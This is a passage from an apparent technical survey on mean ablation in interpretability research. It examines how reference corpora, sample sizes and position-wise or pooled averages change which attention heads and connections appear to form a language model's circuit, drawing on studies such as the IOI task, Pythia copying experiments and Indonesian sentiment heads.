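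The replication also compared setting the nodes that were off to zero with setting them to their pretraining mean. Zeros gave smaller circuits in all but one comparison, and usually much smaller ones. This is surprising if zeros are the more destructive choice, because a more destructive background should force a circuit to include more nodes. The design of Gao and colleagues' models may explain the result. Only about one activation in four is nonzero, and they chose the normalisation step so that zero would have a special meaning. Zeros may therefore disrupt later layers less than means do, as appeared to be the case in the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

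Normalisation is another possible explanation. Setting most nodes to zero makes the residual stream shorter, and the last normalisation step then enlarges whatever is left, so a few nodes can have the influence that many had in the full model. When the researcher fixed the normalisation scale at its value in the intact model, the circuits became much larger. The effect is probably weaker with mean ablation, because the constants it inserts contribute to the residual stream's length.

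The replication's more worrying results concern pruning in general. In one test, the researcher changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There was no reason for the original model to have learned this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. On the ordinary pronoun task, pruning needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. Pruning searches over so many possible subsets of nodes that it can evidently assemble a mechanism the model never used.

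The researcher also tested whether the circuits generalise the way the model does. In the simplified IOI task, the model reads a sentence about two people and has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The researcher pruned only on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by finding the gender of the first name, or by finding the gender of the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. The second method always gives the wrong answer when both names have the same gender. The full model still got 81% of these same-gender sentences right, compared with 89% of the others. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that almost never chose the right pronoun when the genders matched.

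Individual nodes also sometimes changed roles. One responded to female names in the pruned model but to male names in the original. Such changes make ablating the circuit from the full model a weaker test. If the full model needs a node for one purpose and the circuit uses it for another, the ablation will show that the node is necessary even though the explanation of what it does is wrong.

These tests show that a small circuit with a low loss can be misleading, but they don't show how often this happens with the pretraining mean, because the researcher had already switched to zeros. Of these results, only the comparison of circuit sizes varied the ablation value while holding the rest of the method fixed. In hindsight, the researcher thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes needed to match a pronoun to a name. Nobody in the exchange tested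 this, but it points to a weakness in using circuit size to choose between ablation methods. A reference value can make circuits smaller because it keeps the right background in place, or because it makes the search more likely to find a misleading circuit.

### Web text as the reference

General text has a different justification when the aim is to change a model. Li and colleagues wanted to make GPT-2 less toxic and leave its other behaviour intact. They averaged over 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages modelled on GPT-2's training data, to approximate the training set. They then searched for a small number of connections to cut so that the loss would stay low on web text and rise on toxic comments.

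The formula for variance plus shift shows why a web-text mean makes sense here. Of all constants, it causes the smallest average squared change to the activation on general text, while on toxic text it causes an additional shift. That shift may be a nuisance to a researcher measuring importance, but it is useful to one who wants to break a behaviour. Li and colleagues did not make this argument, and its strength depends on how well squared change measures damage.

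The search selected 84 of the model's 11,611 connections for ablation with means and 12 with zeros. The average toxicity of the model's continuations, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.45 to 0.28 with means and to 0.33 with zeros. The loss on web text fell from 4.26 to 4.18 with means and rose to 4.28 with zeros. The loss can fall below the unedited model's because the search directly rewarded low loss on web text. The two runs also weighted the toxic comments differently, at 0.15 for means and 0.2 for zeros, so the numbers of connections are not strictly comparable. Still, the search would be expected to select fewer connections with zeros if each zero did more damage.

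This result is consistent with the replication, even though zeros led to fewer ablations here and more there. Li and colleagues counted the connections they had to cut to break a behaviour, whereas the replication counted the nodes needed to preserve one. A more damaging constant breaks a behaviour with fewer cuts. Whether it raises or lowers the number of nodes needed depends on how well the rest of the model tolerates it, and the sparse models tolerate zeros unusually well.

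Recent work also uses web text when researchers want to measure the model's ordinary predictions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* ablates heads and measures the loss on 10,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in addition to running tests on prompts with worked examples. For the loss measurement, it replaces the heads' outputs with averages over natural text at every position, instead of averages over the 29 tasks. In both experiments, the averages come from the same kind of text as the measurement, so the shift should be small.

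As a result, ablating a given head inserts a different constant in each experiment. A head that matters for the worked examples but not for web text may do a more specialised job, or its output may vary more on the prompts with examples. Researchers use the two experiments to study different questions, and each constant is a sensible choice for the question being studied. But readers would misread the comparison if they assumed that "mean ablation" was the same intervention in both.

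When researchers compute a mean over web text and also test on web text, they are in effect using a task mean, where the task is predicting ordinary text. This avoids the problems of a large mean shift, which arise when the mean and the test data come from different distributions. For example, Gao and colleagues freeze nodes at their pretraining mean but test the circuit on 20 narrow tasks.

### Averages from another language

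Some reference distributions are neither the test prompts nor general text. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that classify sentiment in Indonesian text, then tested the same heads in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau. They wanted to adapt a model to these languages by training only the heads that matter, because labelled texts are scarce. They computed every mean from 75 Indonesian examples and used the same means to ablate heads in all five languages.

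Ordinary sentences have no obvious counterpart to an ABC prompt, since it's hard to remove the sentiment of a review and keep everything else. Searching for the heads in Indonesian was a second practical difficulty. Nur'aini and colleagues therefore averaged over real examples, with equal numbers of negative, neutral and positive texts so that the mean would not favour a label. Their method splits each head's activation into the mean and the deviation from it, then traces how the deviation contributes to the right answer, so the reference distribution determines what counts as a signal before anyone ablates a head.

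For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, the search selected about 63 of 512 heads. The table compares these heads with the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. Faithfulness is the percentage of the full model's accuracy that remains when only the chosen heads are active, and knockout is the percentage lost when those heads are ablated.

| Test language | Faithfulness, circuit | Faithfulness, random heads | Knockout, circuit | Knockout, random heads |
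|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 81.0 | 43.0 | 52.8 | 14.1 |
| Acehnese | 88.4 | 60.8 | 37.9 | 17.7 |
| Buginese | 102.6 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 1.5 |
| Javanese | 82.5 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 20.8 |
| Minangkabau | 91.0 | 61.6 | 34.9 | 15.5 |

The selected heads beat the random ones in every language on both measures, so the Indonesian means did not prevent the method from finding heads that matter in other languages. The differences between languages are harder to interpret. Faithfulness is higher in all four target languages than in Indonesian, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the Indonesian means do no harm there, because both measures are relative to the full model's accuracy. A model that classifies half of the texts correctly and then falls to guessing among three labels still keeps 67% of its accuracy. High faithfulness on Buginese, where random heads also keep 88%, may mainly reflect the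 full model's low accuracy.

In target languages such as Javanese, the ablation also replaces what a head computed about a sentence's sentiment with the head's typical output on Indonesian. If the head also carries information about the language, later layers may receive conflicting signals. Part of the 43.3% knockout on Javanese could come from that conflict.

Nur'aini and colleagues repeated the tests with zero ablation. Averaged over the five languages, the circuit's faithfulness fell from 89% to 57% in the 1-billion-parameter model, while its knockout score changed only from 37% to 35%. In the 3-billion-parameter model, its average knockout score fell from 30% to 16% but remained higher than that of any other group of heads. Its faithfulness under zero ablation was 64%, below the 70% for a group of heads that the search had scored as nearly irrelevant. The researchers trust knockout more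 in this test because heads outside the circuit can retain accuracy without being specific to the task.

These checks make it less likely that the choice of heads depends entirely on the Indonesian mean. They do not measure the effect of the reference language, because zeros differ from an Indonesian average in more than language. Comparing the Indonesian mean with a mean over the target language would isolate that effect. NusaX, the dataset that Nur'aini and colleagues used, contains the same texts in Indonesian and in each of the local languages. A researcher could compute one mean over 75 Indonesian texts and another over their Javanese translations, then ablate the same heads on the same Javanese sentences with each mean. Any difference in accuracy would come from the language of the reference texts.

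## How much does the choice change which components look important?

No published experiment seems to have measured this directly. A direct test would ablate the same components on the same task prompts, score the model the same way, and change only the texts used to compute the average, for example from task prompts to web pages. Existing experiments change something similar, and their results are mixed. Changing the replacement value has reordered whole circuits and made one attention head's apparent effect disappear. Other findings have held under every replacement researchers tried, and most of these were large effects or comparisons between two ablations of the same kind.

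### Changing the prompts behind the replacement

The experiment closest to a change of corpus is by Zhang and colleagues, who tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. In their version of the IOI task, GPT-2 small chooses only between the two names in the sentence, and it chose the wrong one in 884 of 100,000 prompts. They kept the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues' circuit running and replaced the other heads' outputs with means over ABC prompts. The circuit then made the same choice as the full model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong, choosing the right name on the rest.

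They then tried what they call error-conditioned replacements, which apparently come from prompts that the model gets wrong. The circuit reproduced more of the model's errors, whether the replacements were means or single activations. Zhang and colleagues report the direction of this change but not its size. They also found that a much simpler intervention, adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name, did at least as well and caused about as much harm on prompts that the model gets right. They tuned the constant on the prompts in the evaluation that the model gets right, which gives this method some advantage.

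This is probably because an average keeps whatever its reference prompts have in common. Prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong may share a bias towards the repeated name, which the ablated heads would then add to every prompt. Suppose the circuit prefers the right name by 0.5 logits on a prompt that the full model gets wrong, and by 3 logits on a prompt that the full model gets right. A constant bias of 1 logit towards the repeated name would make the circuit wrong on the first prompt and leave it right on the second. The circuit would then agree with the model on both prompts, even though the replacement values contain no information about why the model failed on the first.

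The same study suggests how the choice of reference prompts could determine whether a head looks important. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads that would make the circuit reproduce more of the errors. After they added 63 combinations of a head and a token position, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors on new prompts, up from 14.2%, or 137 more errors. Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to". When they replaced that information with the corresponding information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object, the circuit gave the right name again on 107 of the 137 prompts.

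The original circuit lacked this information because the ABC prompts had random objects and places as well as random names, so averaging over them erased the object. If the reference prompts had changed only the names, the ablated heads would still have supplied "bone". The circuit might then have made some of the same mistakes without the extra heads, and a researcher would have had less reason to add them. Nobody seems to have tried this, though it would only require a different rule for filling in the templates.

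*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) varied the task prompts and the replacement activations together. In its copying task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The researchers drew all the words in a prompt from one of four bands, based on word frequency in the model's pretraining data, or from a mix of the bands in a fifth condition. They searched for circuits with ACDC, a method that goes through a model's connections one at a time and removes each one whose resample ablation barely changes the output. The replacement activations came from prompts in the same band, with random words in place of the repeated five.

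They ran the search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, a family of open language models, and obtained 75 circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections found in both divided by the number found in at least one. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 38.5% for circuits from the same band and 36.6% for circuits from different bands. In the smallest model, the averages were 79.5% and 76.3%. Changing the vocabulary made a statistically reliable difference, but it was small compared with the difference between two searches on fresh samples from the same band.

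Rare and common words differ much less than IOI sentences and web pages do, so the effect of the corpus could be larger than these figures suggest. The figures do show how much a list of important connections can change even when the corpus stays the same. A researcher who compared a task mean with a general-text mean would have to show that the two resulting lists differ more than two lists from the same corpus do.

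Other choices in the search can matter much more than vocabulary did here. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scored components on the same task with two methods, and the resulting circuits overlapped by only 23% on average. By comparison, the circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

### A model with a known circuit

In a trained model, nobody knows the true circuit, so when two ablations give different results, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by using Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model takes a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The model has two layers with one attention head each, and the program uses only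 the head in the second layer.

That head uses its direct connection from the input only to get the position of each letter, presumably to work out which letters count as "so far". Under zero ablation the connection belongs to the circuit, because zeros erase the positions the head needs, but under resample ablation it doesn't, because an activation from another string carries the same positions and leaves the output unchanged.

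Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, had earlier tested it and two other search methods on this model. They scored the methods against the circuit that zero ablation requires, although all three use or approximate resample ablation, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and scored all three against the circuit that resample ablation requires, which all three recovered perfectly. The methods had appeared to fail because Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit with one kind of ablation and searched for it with another.

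A position-wise mean would agree with resampling here whichever strings were averaged, because it also preserves the positions, and these are the same in any corpus. A pooled mean would erase the positions and probably bring the connection back into the circuit. The weights, task and metric are the same in every case, so this small model proves that whether a connection belongs to a circuit can depend on the replacement alone. But the model has only a handful of connections, so we can't tell from it how often this happens in trained models.

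The copying experiments suggest that the choice can have a large effect on which components look important. The original and altered prompts are identical for their first 16 words, and a Pythia model's activations at each word depend only on that word and earlier ones. Resampling therefore changes nothing until the repeated words begin, so ACDC can remove a connection that matters only at earlier positions without affecting the model's output. Bayat Makou and colleagues later tested the circuits with position-wise means over the altered prompts, which also erase the identity of the early words. In Pythia-410M, the connections found in all five conditions reached 51% accuracy under resampling but at most 0.5% with means.

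The lost early words are probably a large part of the reason, although the circuits also had an advantage under resampling because the search that found them used it. The result contradicts the common description of mean ablation as the gentler method. A mean is gentler than a single activation from an unrelated prompt, but it can destroy much more than an activation from a nearly identical prompt.

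### Means against single activations

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared two ways of ablating the heads outside the IOI circuit. They replaced the heads' activations with means over 100 ABC prompts, then with activations from single ABC prompts. The circuit recovered less of the logit difference with single prompts (p = 0.00001). When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, the gap was no longer significant.

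Other parts of the procedure also affected the score. Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating heads, and ablating every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions named in the circuit. Under the procedure that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of their circuit, the median score was well over 100%, so the published 87% was one of many scores the same circuit could have received. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

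Zhang and colleagues have since compared means with single activations on eight circuits. Four are for IOI, and four are for a task in which a small attention-only model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Both tasks include a circuit found by hand, circuits from ACDC, and one from EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of each connection from gradients. Edge Pruning, which learns an on-off switch for each connection, produced another IOI circuit. They measured faithfulness with the empty circuit as the baseline, so a score of 1 is a perfect match.

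| Task | Circuit | Faithfulness with means | Faithfulness with single activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 |
| IOI | ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 |
| IOI | EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 |
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 |
| Python documentation | Found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 |
| Python documentation | ACDC, 129 connections | 0.729 | 0.918 |
| Python documentation | ACDC, 52 connections | 0.990 | 0.866 |
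| Python documentation | EAP-IG | 0.651 | 0.842 |

On IOI, the Edge Pruning circuit's score is the furthest from 1 when the replacements are means and the closest when they are single activations. The circuit found by hand falls from second best with means to last with single activations, and it does the same on the Python task. Researchers looking for the best circuit would therefore choose a different one for each kind of replacement, even though both kinds come from the same type of altered prompt.

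The comparison is somewhat unfair to mean ablation because Zhang and colleagues selected the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits for scoring at least 0.85 with single activations on a separate set of prompts. This selection can't explain why the circuits found by hand do so much worse with single activations.

All four IOI circuits score higher with means, but two of the Python circuits score lower. The amount of text the paired prompts share may partly explain this difference. An ABC prompt shares only its template with the IOI sentence, and a mean computed for that template also preserves it. A single activation from the ABC prompt also brings in names that don't belong in the sentence. In the Python task, the altered prompt has different argument names but apparently keeps the rest of the text, including the words that describe each argument. A single activation from that prompt preserves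 those words but a mean over many prompts does not, as with the early words in the copying task.

Replacement activations from a single prompt can be misleading, as a third task shows. Pythia-2.8B has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activations with means, its accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, accuracy was 0%, because the replacement always favors a wrong answer. The proposed circuit also scored 0% with these activations, but much higher with means. This doesn't refute the original claim, since the researchers who proposed the circuit were looking for where the model recalls the fact, not for every component involved. But a reader who saw only the 0% might conclude that the circuit had nothing to do with sport.

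### Effects that disappeared

Some findings seem to disappear when researchers change the replacement. In the copying experiments, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the connections found in only one frequency band mattered more for that band than for the others. They started from the connections common to all five conditions, added those specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. Under resampling, accuracy improved about 2 or 3 percentage points more on that band, a statistically significant difference in all five models (p at most 0.028). Under mean ablation, the difference was not significant in any of them (p between 0.094 and 0.211).

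In the three largest models, the advantage grew under mean ablation, to between 5 and 7 percentage points, but it was no longer statistically significant. The loss of significance is therefore not good evidence that mean ablation removed the effect. The starting point had also changed, since the common connections kept almost no accuracy in those models once means replaced everything else.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the advantage to resampling itself, mainly because the advantage nearly disappears under zero ablation. That test is weak for the larger models. Under zero ablation, the circuits in the three largest models got fewer than 0.4% of prompts right, and an advantage can't show up when the model fails on every band.

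They were more cautious on a second task, in which the model chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. Only Pythia-410M showed a significant advantage under resampling, of 1.9 percentage points, and that advantage was absent with zeros and means. When they compared the replacements directly, the difference between resampling and means had a p-value of 0.037, or 0.093 after correcting for the number of models tested. They point out that an effect can be significant under one ablation and not another without a real difference between the two.

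A larger disagreement comes from a small experiment that an independent researcher ran in 2026 on Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one layer and found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a word or phrase. To find which attention head drives the feature, the researcher ablated the heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 artificial prompts that each ended by repeating an earlier token. The table shows how the feature's activation changed.

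| Ablated head | Zeros | Mean over the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |
| Head 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the source of the feature under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, ablating a head never lowers the feature's activation, and the largest change comes from a head that had looked irrelevant under zero ablation. The researcher had drafted a write-up of head 3's role before trying means, and concluded that the zeros had produced an artefact by giving later parts of the model an input they never receive in training.

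The reference distribution is another possible explanation, and the same problem led Wang and colleagues to use ABC prompts. Every prompt ended with a repeated token, so a mean taken at the last token would preserve any signal of repetition. The feature would then stay active even if the ablated head normally activated it. A mean pooled across positions would contain less of that signal because most positions come before the repetition, so this explanation depends on how the researcher computed the average.

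The experiment therefore can't establish whether head 3 drives the feature. Ablating with a mean over similar prompts without a repetition would be more informative. If the feature's activation still fell sharply, that would support the original claim about head 3. Otherwise, the zeros would be the more likely explanation for the original result. The researcher used such prompts to identify the feature but not to ablate the heads. The result also comes from one layer of one model, and the researcher warned against relying on the exact percentages.

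Zeros and means can disagree about whole circuits too, as in the weight-sparse models where zeros usually gave much smaller circuits.

### Findings that held

The agreement is probably most striking in the study of off-by-one addition, where all three replacements made the models go back to ordinary addition. The result with zeros is particularly useful because zeros contain nothing about addition, whereas a mean over ordinary addition might itself have pushed the models towards ordinary answers.

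*Beyond Importance* (2026) divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components, each within one layer, and ranks them by how much intervening on each group changes the answer over 500 pairs of factual recall prompts. The MLP block in the first layer ranked first whether activations were replaced with means over the prompts, with zeros, or with activations from the paired prompt.

The paper also tests whether a group passes on specific content. A group meets this test if swapping in the wrong content has a larger effect than deleting the content. The two groups the paper focuses on met it with both means and zeros, though according to the paper, the margin should be smaller with means. This is good evidence that the most important group stays the same, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the ranking, and it comes from a very coarse division of the model. An attention block in GPT-2 small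 contains 12 heads, and their order of importance could change a great deal while the block kept its rank.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks, across six tasks and five language models, and reached the same conclusions with zero ablation and mean ablation. For each task, the researchers found the components that mattered in at least half of 1,000 examples, then ablated them and measured the loss of accuracy on that task and on the others. With zero ablation, a task lost about as much accuracy when they ablated another task's circuit as when they ablated its own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points for circuits found with EAP-IG and 5.4 for those found with another method. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task.

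The replacement value could have had little effect on which components that study's circuits included. Both search methods score a component by the difference between its activations on a normal prompt and an altered one, multiplied by an estimate of how much the output depends on that activation. The study used zeros only when testing the circuits. The agreement supports the claim that circuits of heads and MLP blocks are unspecific, but it doesn't show that searches based on zeros and on means would select the same components.

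Zhang and colleagues checked their 63 additions to the IOI circuit in a similar way. With means, the additions had raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. With single activations, they raised it from 40.9% to 60.9%, which is still a clear improvement but only a third as large. On prompts that the model gets right, agreement fell by 0.4 percentage points with means and rose by 6.3 with single activations.

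Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case in which they knew that different components did different jobs. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, with a cue at the start of the prompt to indicate which one applies. Under the first rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. Under the second, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules.

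In six of the seven models, mean ablation separated the rules cleanly. In one of these, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers lowered accuracy on copying from 100% to 0% and left the memorised answers intact. Ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers lowered accuracy on the memorised answers to 20% and left copying at 99%. The researchers then ran ACDC on the six models with resample ablation, which uses single activations instead of means, and found the same division of components between the rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

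Even in the Gemma experiment, ablating head 6 reduced a second feature, which responds to parallel or repeated phrasing, by about 30% whether the researcher used zeros or means.

### What separates the stable findings from the unstable ones

The size of the effect partly explains the difference. The models in the addition study switched from one kind of answer to another, and the two-rule models lost one skill completely. A somewhat better or worse constant couldn't have hidden either result. The advantage within a frequency band was only 2 or 3 points, small enough for noise to obscure. But a large effect won't necessarily hold up under a different constant, as the 57% effect of head 3 shows.

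Comparisons are also more robust than absolute scores. When Bayat Makou and colleagues switched from resampling to means, the accuracy of the common connections in Pythia-410M collapsed, but the connections specific to one band still helped the other bands 81% as much as their own, compared with 96% under resampling. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* likewise compares a task's own circuit with other tasks' circuits. If zeros do damage simply because they are unusual, the damage occurs on both sides of the comparison, and much of it should cancel.

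The choice of replacement affects the scores much less when most of the model is left intact. Testing a circuit means replacing everything outside it, so the model runs with many constants at once, in a combination that does not occur when it runs normally. In the copying experiments, replacing components with zeros left the three largest models with almost no accuracy when the researchers kept only the selected connections. The same models retained between 35% and 90% when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the selected components.

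The most important factor in choosing a corpus is whether the component's signal is constant across the reference texts. This determines the result in the Tracr model and would explain the disagreement over head 3. It also limits what we can conclude from the addition study. The heads in that study carry the information that the model should add one. Zeros lack that information, and an average over ordinary addition problems should lack it too. An average over off-by-one problems would be an equally natural task mean, but it would contain the information, so ablating the heads with it might have changed very little. Three replacements can give the same result because they all lack the same signal, and a researcher who tried only those three would overestimate how robust the result was.

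The published record may also be skewed. Researchers usually try a second kind of ablation to defend a result they already believe, and if the result doesn't hold, they may drop the project without publishing it. Researchers who study ablation methods have the opposite incentive, because disagreement between methods is the interesting outcome. The proportion of published findings that hold under a second ablation is therefore a poor guide to how often a new finding will.

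For small changes, a short calculation shows which components should be most sensitive to the corpus. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the component's activation, that is, how fast the score changes as the activation changes. The component's importance under reference distribution $D$ is then approximately

$$I_D \approx \mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\,[(a(x)-\mu_D)\cdot g(x)]$$

EAP-IG uses a product of the same kind. Subtracting the importance under the task mean $\mu_T$ from the importance under a general-text mean $\mu_G$ leaves

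$$I_G - I_T \approx (\mu_T-\mu_G)\cdot \mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\,[g(x)]$$

The change in importance is the mean shift multiplied by the average sensitivity of the score. This matches the earlier two-head example, where only head N had a mean shift and only the right name's logit responded to it.

A component can also look less important under the general-text mean than under the task mean, or even harmful. The general-text mean always disturbs the activation at least as much, measured by the average squared change, but the extra disturbance may happen to push the model towards the right answer.

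Two components swap places when the lower-scoring one gains more on the other than the original gap between them. Suppose one has an importance of 1.0 under the task mean and another has 0.6. If switching to the general-text mean adds 0.1 to the first and 0.7 to the second, their scores become 1.1 and 1.3. Swaps should therefore be most common among components with similar scores, and a component far ahead of the rest is more likely to keep its place. The linear approximation is least reliable for large mean shifts, where the model's response stops being linear. The choice of corpus should also matter most for these shifts.

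## How many prompts and which token positions should the average cover?

A researcher who has chosen ABC prompts as the reference texts still has to decide how many to use, and whether to compute one average for each token position or a single average over all positions.

### The small sample behind the 87%

When Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, its faithfulness rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the average. They report in an online summary that about four prompts were enough in their rerun to reproduce the 87% faithfulness that Wang and colleagues published. According to their paper, the original experiment used around seven examples per template.

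Miller and colleagues suspect that the small sample was an accident. The official public version of the IOI code divides the number of prompts a user requests among all the templates. A request for 100 prompts over 15 templates would leave six or seven for each average, which fits the figure in their paper. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on different code, but Miller and colleagues think the public version probably inherited the error from it.

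They also suggest that small samples give lower scores because an average over a few prompts is still weighted towards the names in those prompts, which pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. By contrast, a larger average only removes information.

### The size of the error

In the two-head example, head S's output of +3 or −3 has a variance of 9, so the noise in an average over $n$ random prompts has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{n}$. S normally contributes 6 to the logit difference. Because it moves the two names' logits in opposite directions, an error in the average changes that difference by twice as much.

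| Prompts in the average | Standard error of the mean | Error in the logit difference | Share of the full 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 50% |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 5% |

With four prompts, there is a one in eight chance that S has the same sign on all of them. The average is then +3 or −3, and the ablated head pushes at full strength towards the same position in every sentence, whichever name is correct.

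Mean ablation with only one prompt in the average is resample ablation, so comparing the two methods partly compares sample sizes. Miller and colleagues found lower IOI scores with single prompts, which fits the trend.

It is less obvious why noise should lower an average score. If the right name comes first in half of the test prompts, an error in S's mean raises the logit difference on that half and lowers it by the same amount on the other, or the reverse. These effects would cancel in a linear model, so the hypothesis about wrong names can explain the trend only if there is some nonlinearity. Normalisation could be that nonlinearity, because an error of either sign lengthens the vector and so shrinks what other heads have written. In the earlier normalisation example, the other heads' contribution of 4 becomes 0.80 when the mean of S is off by 3, 0.94 when it is off by 1.5 and 0.997 when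 it is off by 0.3, and this loss doesn't cancel across prompts.

Miller and colleagues also found higher scores on prompts where the correct name comes second. A constant biased towards the second name would produce this pattern, but the circuit may also just handle that order better.

The errors of different heads can also add up. Testing the IOI circuit means replacing the 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads outside the circuit, usually with averages over the same prompts. If ten heads each have an error of 0.3 favoring the same names, the total error is 3, compared with typically about 0.9 if the errors were independent.

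Adding test prompts doesn't reduce the error from the reference sample, because every test prompt receives the same inaccurate average. A study could evaluate a circuit on 10,000 sentences and report a very narrow confidence interval, yet still have this error. To see it, a researcher has to recompute the average from different samples and repeat the ablation. For circuit research in general, *A Variance Analysis of EAP-IG* (2025) recommends a similar procedure called bootstrap resampling, in which researchers draw new samples from the existing prompts, with replacement, and check how much the result varies.

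Balancing the sample can remove some of the error with fewer prompts. A sample of four prompts, two of each kind, gives S a mean of exactly 0. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses a balanced sample to study a model that checks its own answers. It averages over 200 trials, 50 for each combination of a right or wrong answer and a right or wrong verdict, so that the replacement doesn't favour either verdict. The paper adds that such a mean is still not a meaningful "neutral" state for the model. Balancing also works only for differences the researcher has thought of, and it would be hard to balance a sample over 100 first names.

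The number of prompts needed depends on how much the component's output varies. Head N outputs 4 on every task prompt, so one prompt gives its task mean exactly. Estimating its average over web text would take more prompts, because its output there depends on whether a name is likely to come next. Tokens from one web page share a topic and a style, so a thousand of them may carry little more information about a component's average than a few dozen tokens from different pages.

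A coding mistake can shrink the effective sample without anyone noticing. One researcher who reused another team's code for averaging learned features found that it divided each new prompt's update to the running average by the number of the current batch instead of the number of prompts so far. With 40 batches of 16 prompts, the last few batches dominate the result. If the prompts are independent, the average over all 640 is about as noisy as a correct average over 77.

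### Test prompts inside their own average

If a test prompt is also one of the $n$ reference prompts, its own activation makes up $1/n$ of the average, and the ablation leaves that share in place. With four reference prompts, S keeps a quarter of its output and contributes 1.5 to the logit difference when it should contribute nothing. This contribution always favours the right answer, unlike sampling noise.

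The expected squared change in the activation shows the same bias. If $\sigma^2$ is the component's variance on the task and $\hat\mu_n$ its average over $n$ independent task prompts, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a(x)-\hat\mu_n\|^2 = \begin{cases}\sigma^2\,(1+1/n) & \text{if } x \text{ is not in the sample}\\ \sigma^2\,(1-1/n) & \text{if it is}\end{cases}$$

For S with four prompts, these are 11.25 and 6.75. The ablation is too harsh in the first case and too gentle in the second. Both values approach 9 as the number of prompts grows.

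Overlap is therefore a minor concern when the reference sample is large. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) averages each head over 500 random examples and tests its circuits on 100 examples. Even if all 100 were among the 500, each would make up only 0.2% of the average.

Averaging over a single batch is riskier. *Ablation activations*, part of the documentation for Miller and colleagues' auto_circuit software, describes options that average over only the current batch of prompts. If the user chooses the original prompts rather than the altered ones, every test prompt contributes to its own replacement. Batch size, which normally affects only speed and memory, then determines how much of the prompt's signal survives. A batch of eight would preserve an eighth of it.

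The safest approach is to keep the reference set separate from the test set. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures accuracy on 200 examples per task that were not used to find the circuits. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied whether Llama-3 models use the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. They computed their averages from pairs of numbers that did not appear in the evaluation. If they had separated only the prompts, 27 + 45 could have appeared in the reference set as a formula and in the test set as a word problem.

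### One average per position, or one for all

A position-wise mean for the tenth token of "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" covers only the tenth token of each reference prompt. If the prompts share this template, that token is always the name that opens the second clause. A pooled mean covers all 13 tokens (counting the comma) of every prompt, so it mixes names with verbs and prepositions.

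Position-wise and pooled means can give opposite results on the same corpus. Suppose a duplicate token head writes 5 at the tenth token of every 13-token IOI sentence, where the name is repeated, and 0 everywhere else. Its position-wise mean is 5 at the tenth token and 0 elsewhere, so ablation changes nothing. Its pooled mean is 5/13, or about 0.4, so ablation removes nearly all of the signal at the tenth token and adds about 0.4 at each of the other 12.

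The formula for variance plus shift covers this case too. If $\mu_i$ is the mean at position $i$ and $\bar\mu$ the pooled mean, then averaging over prompts and positions gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a_i(x)-\bar\mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|a_i(x)-\mu_i\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_i\,\|\mu_i-\bar\mu\|^2$$

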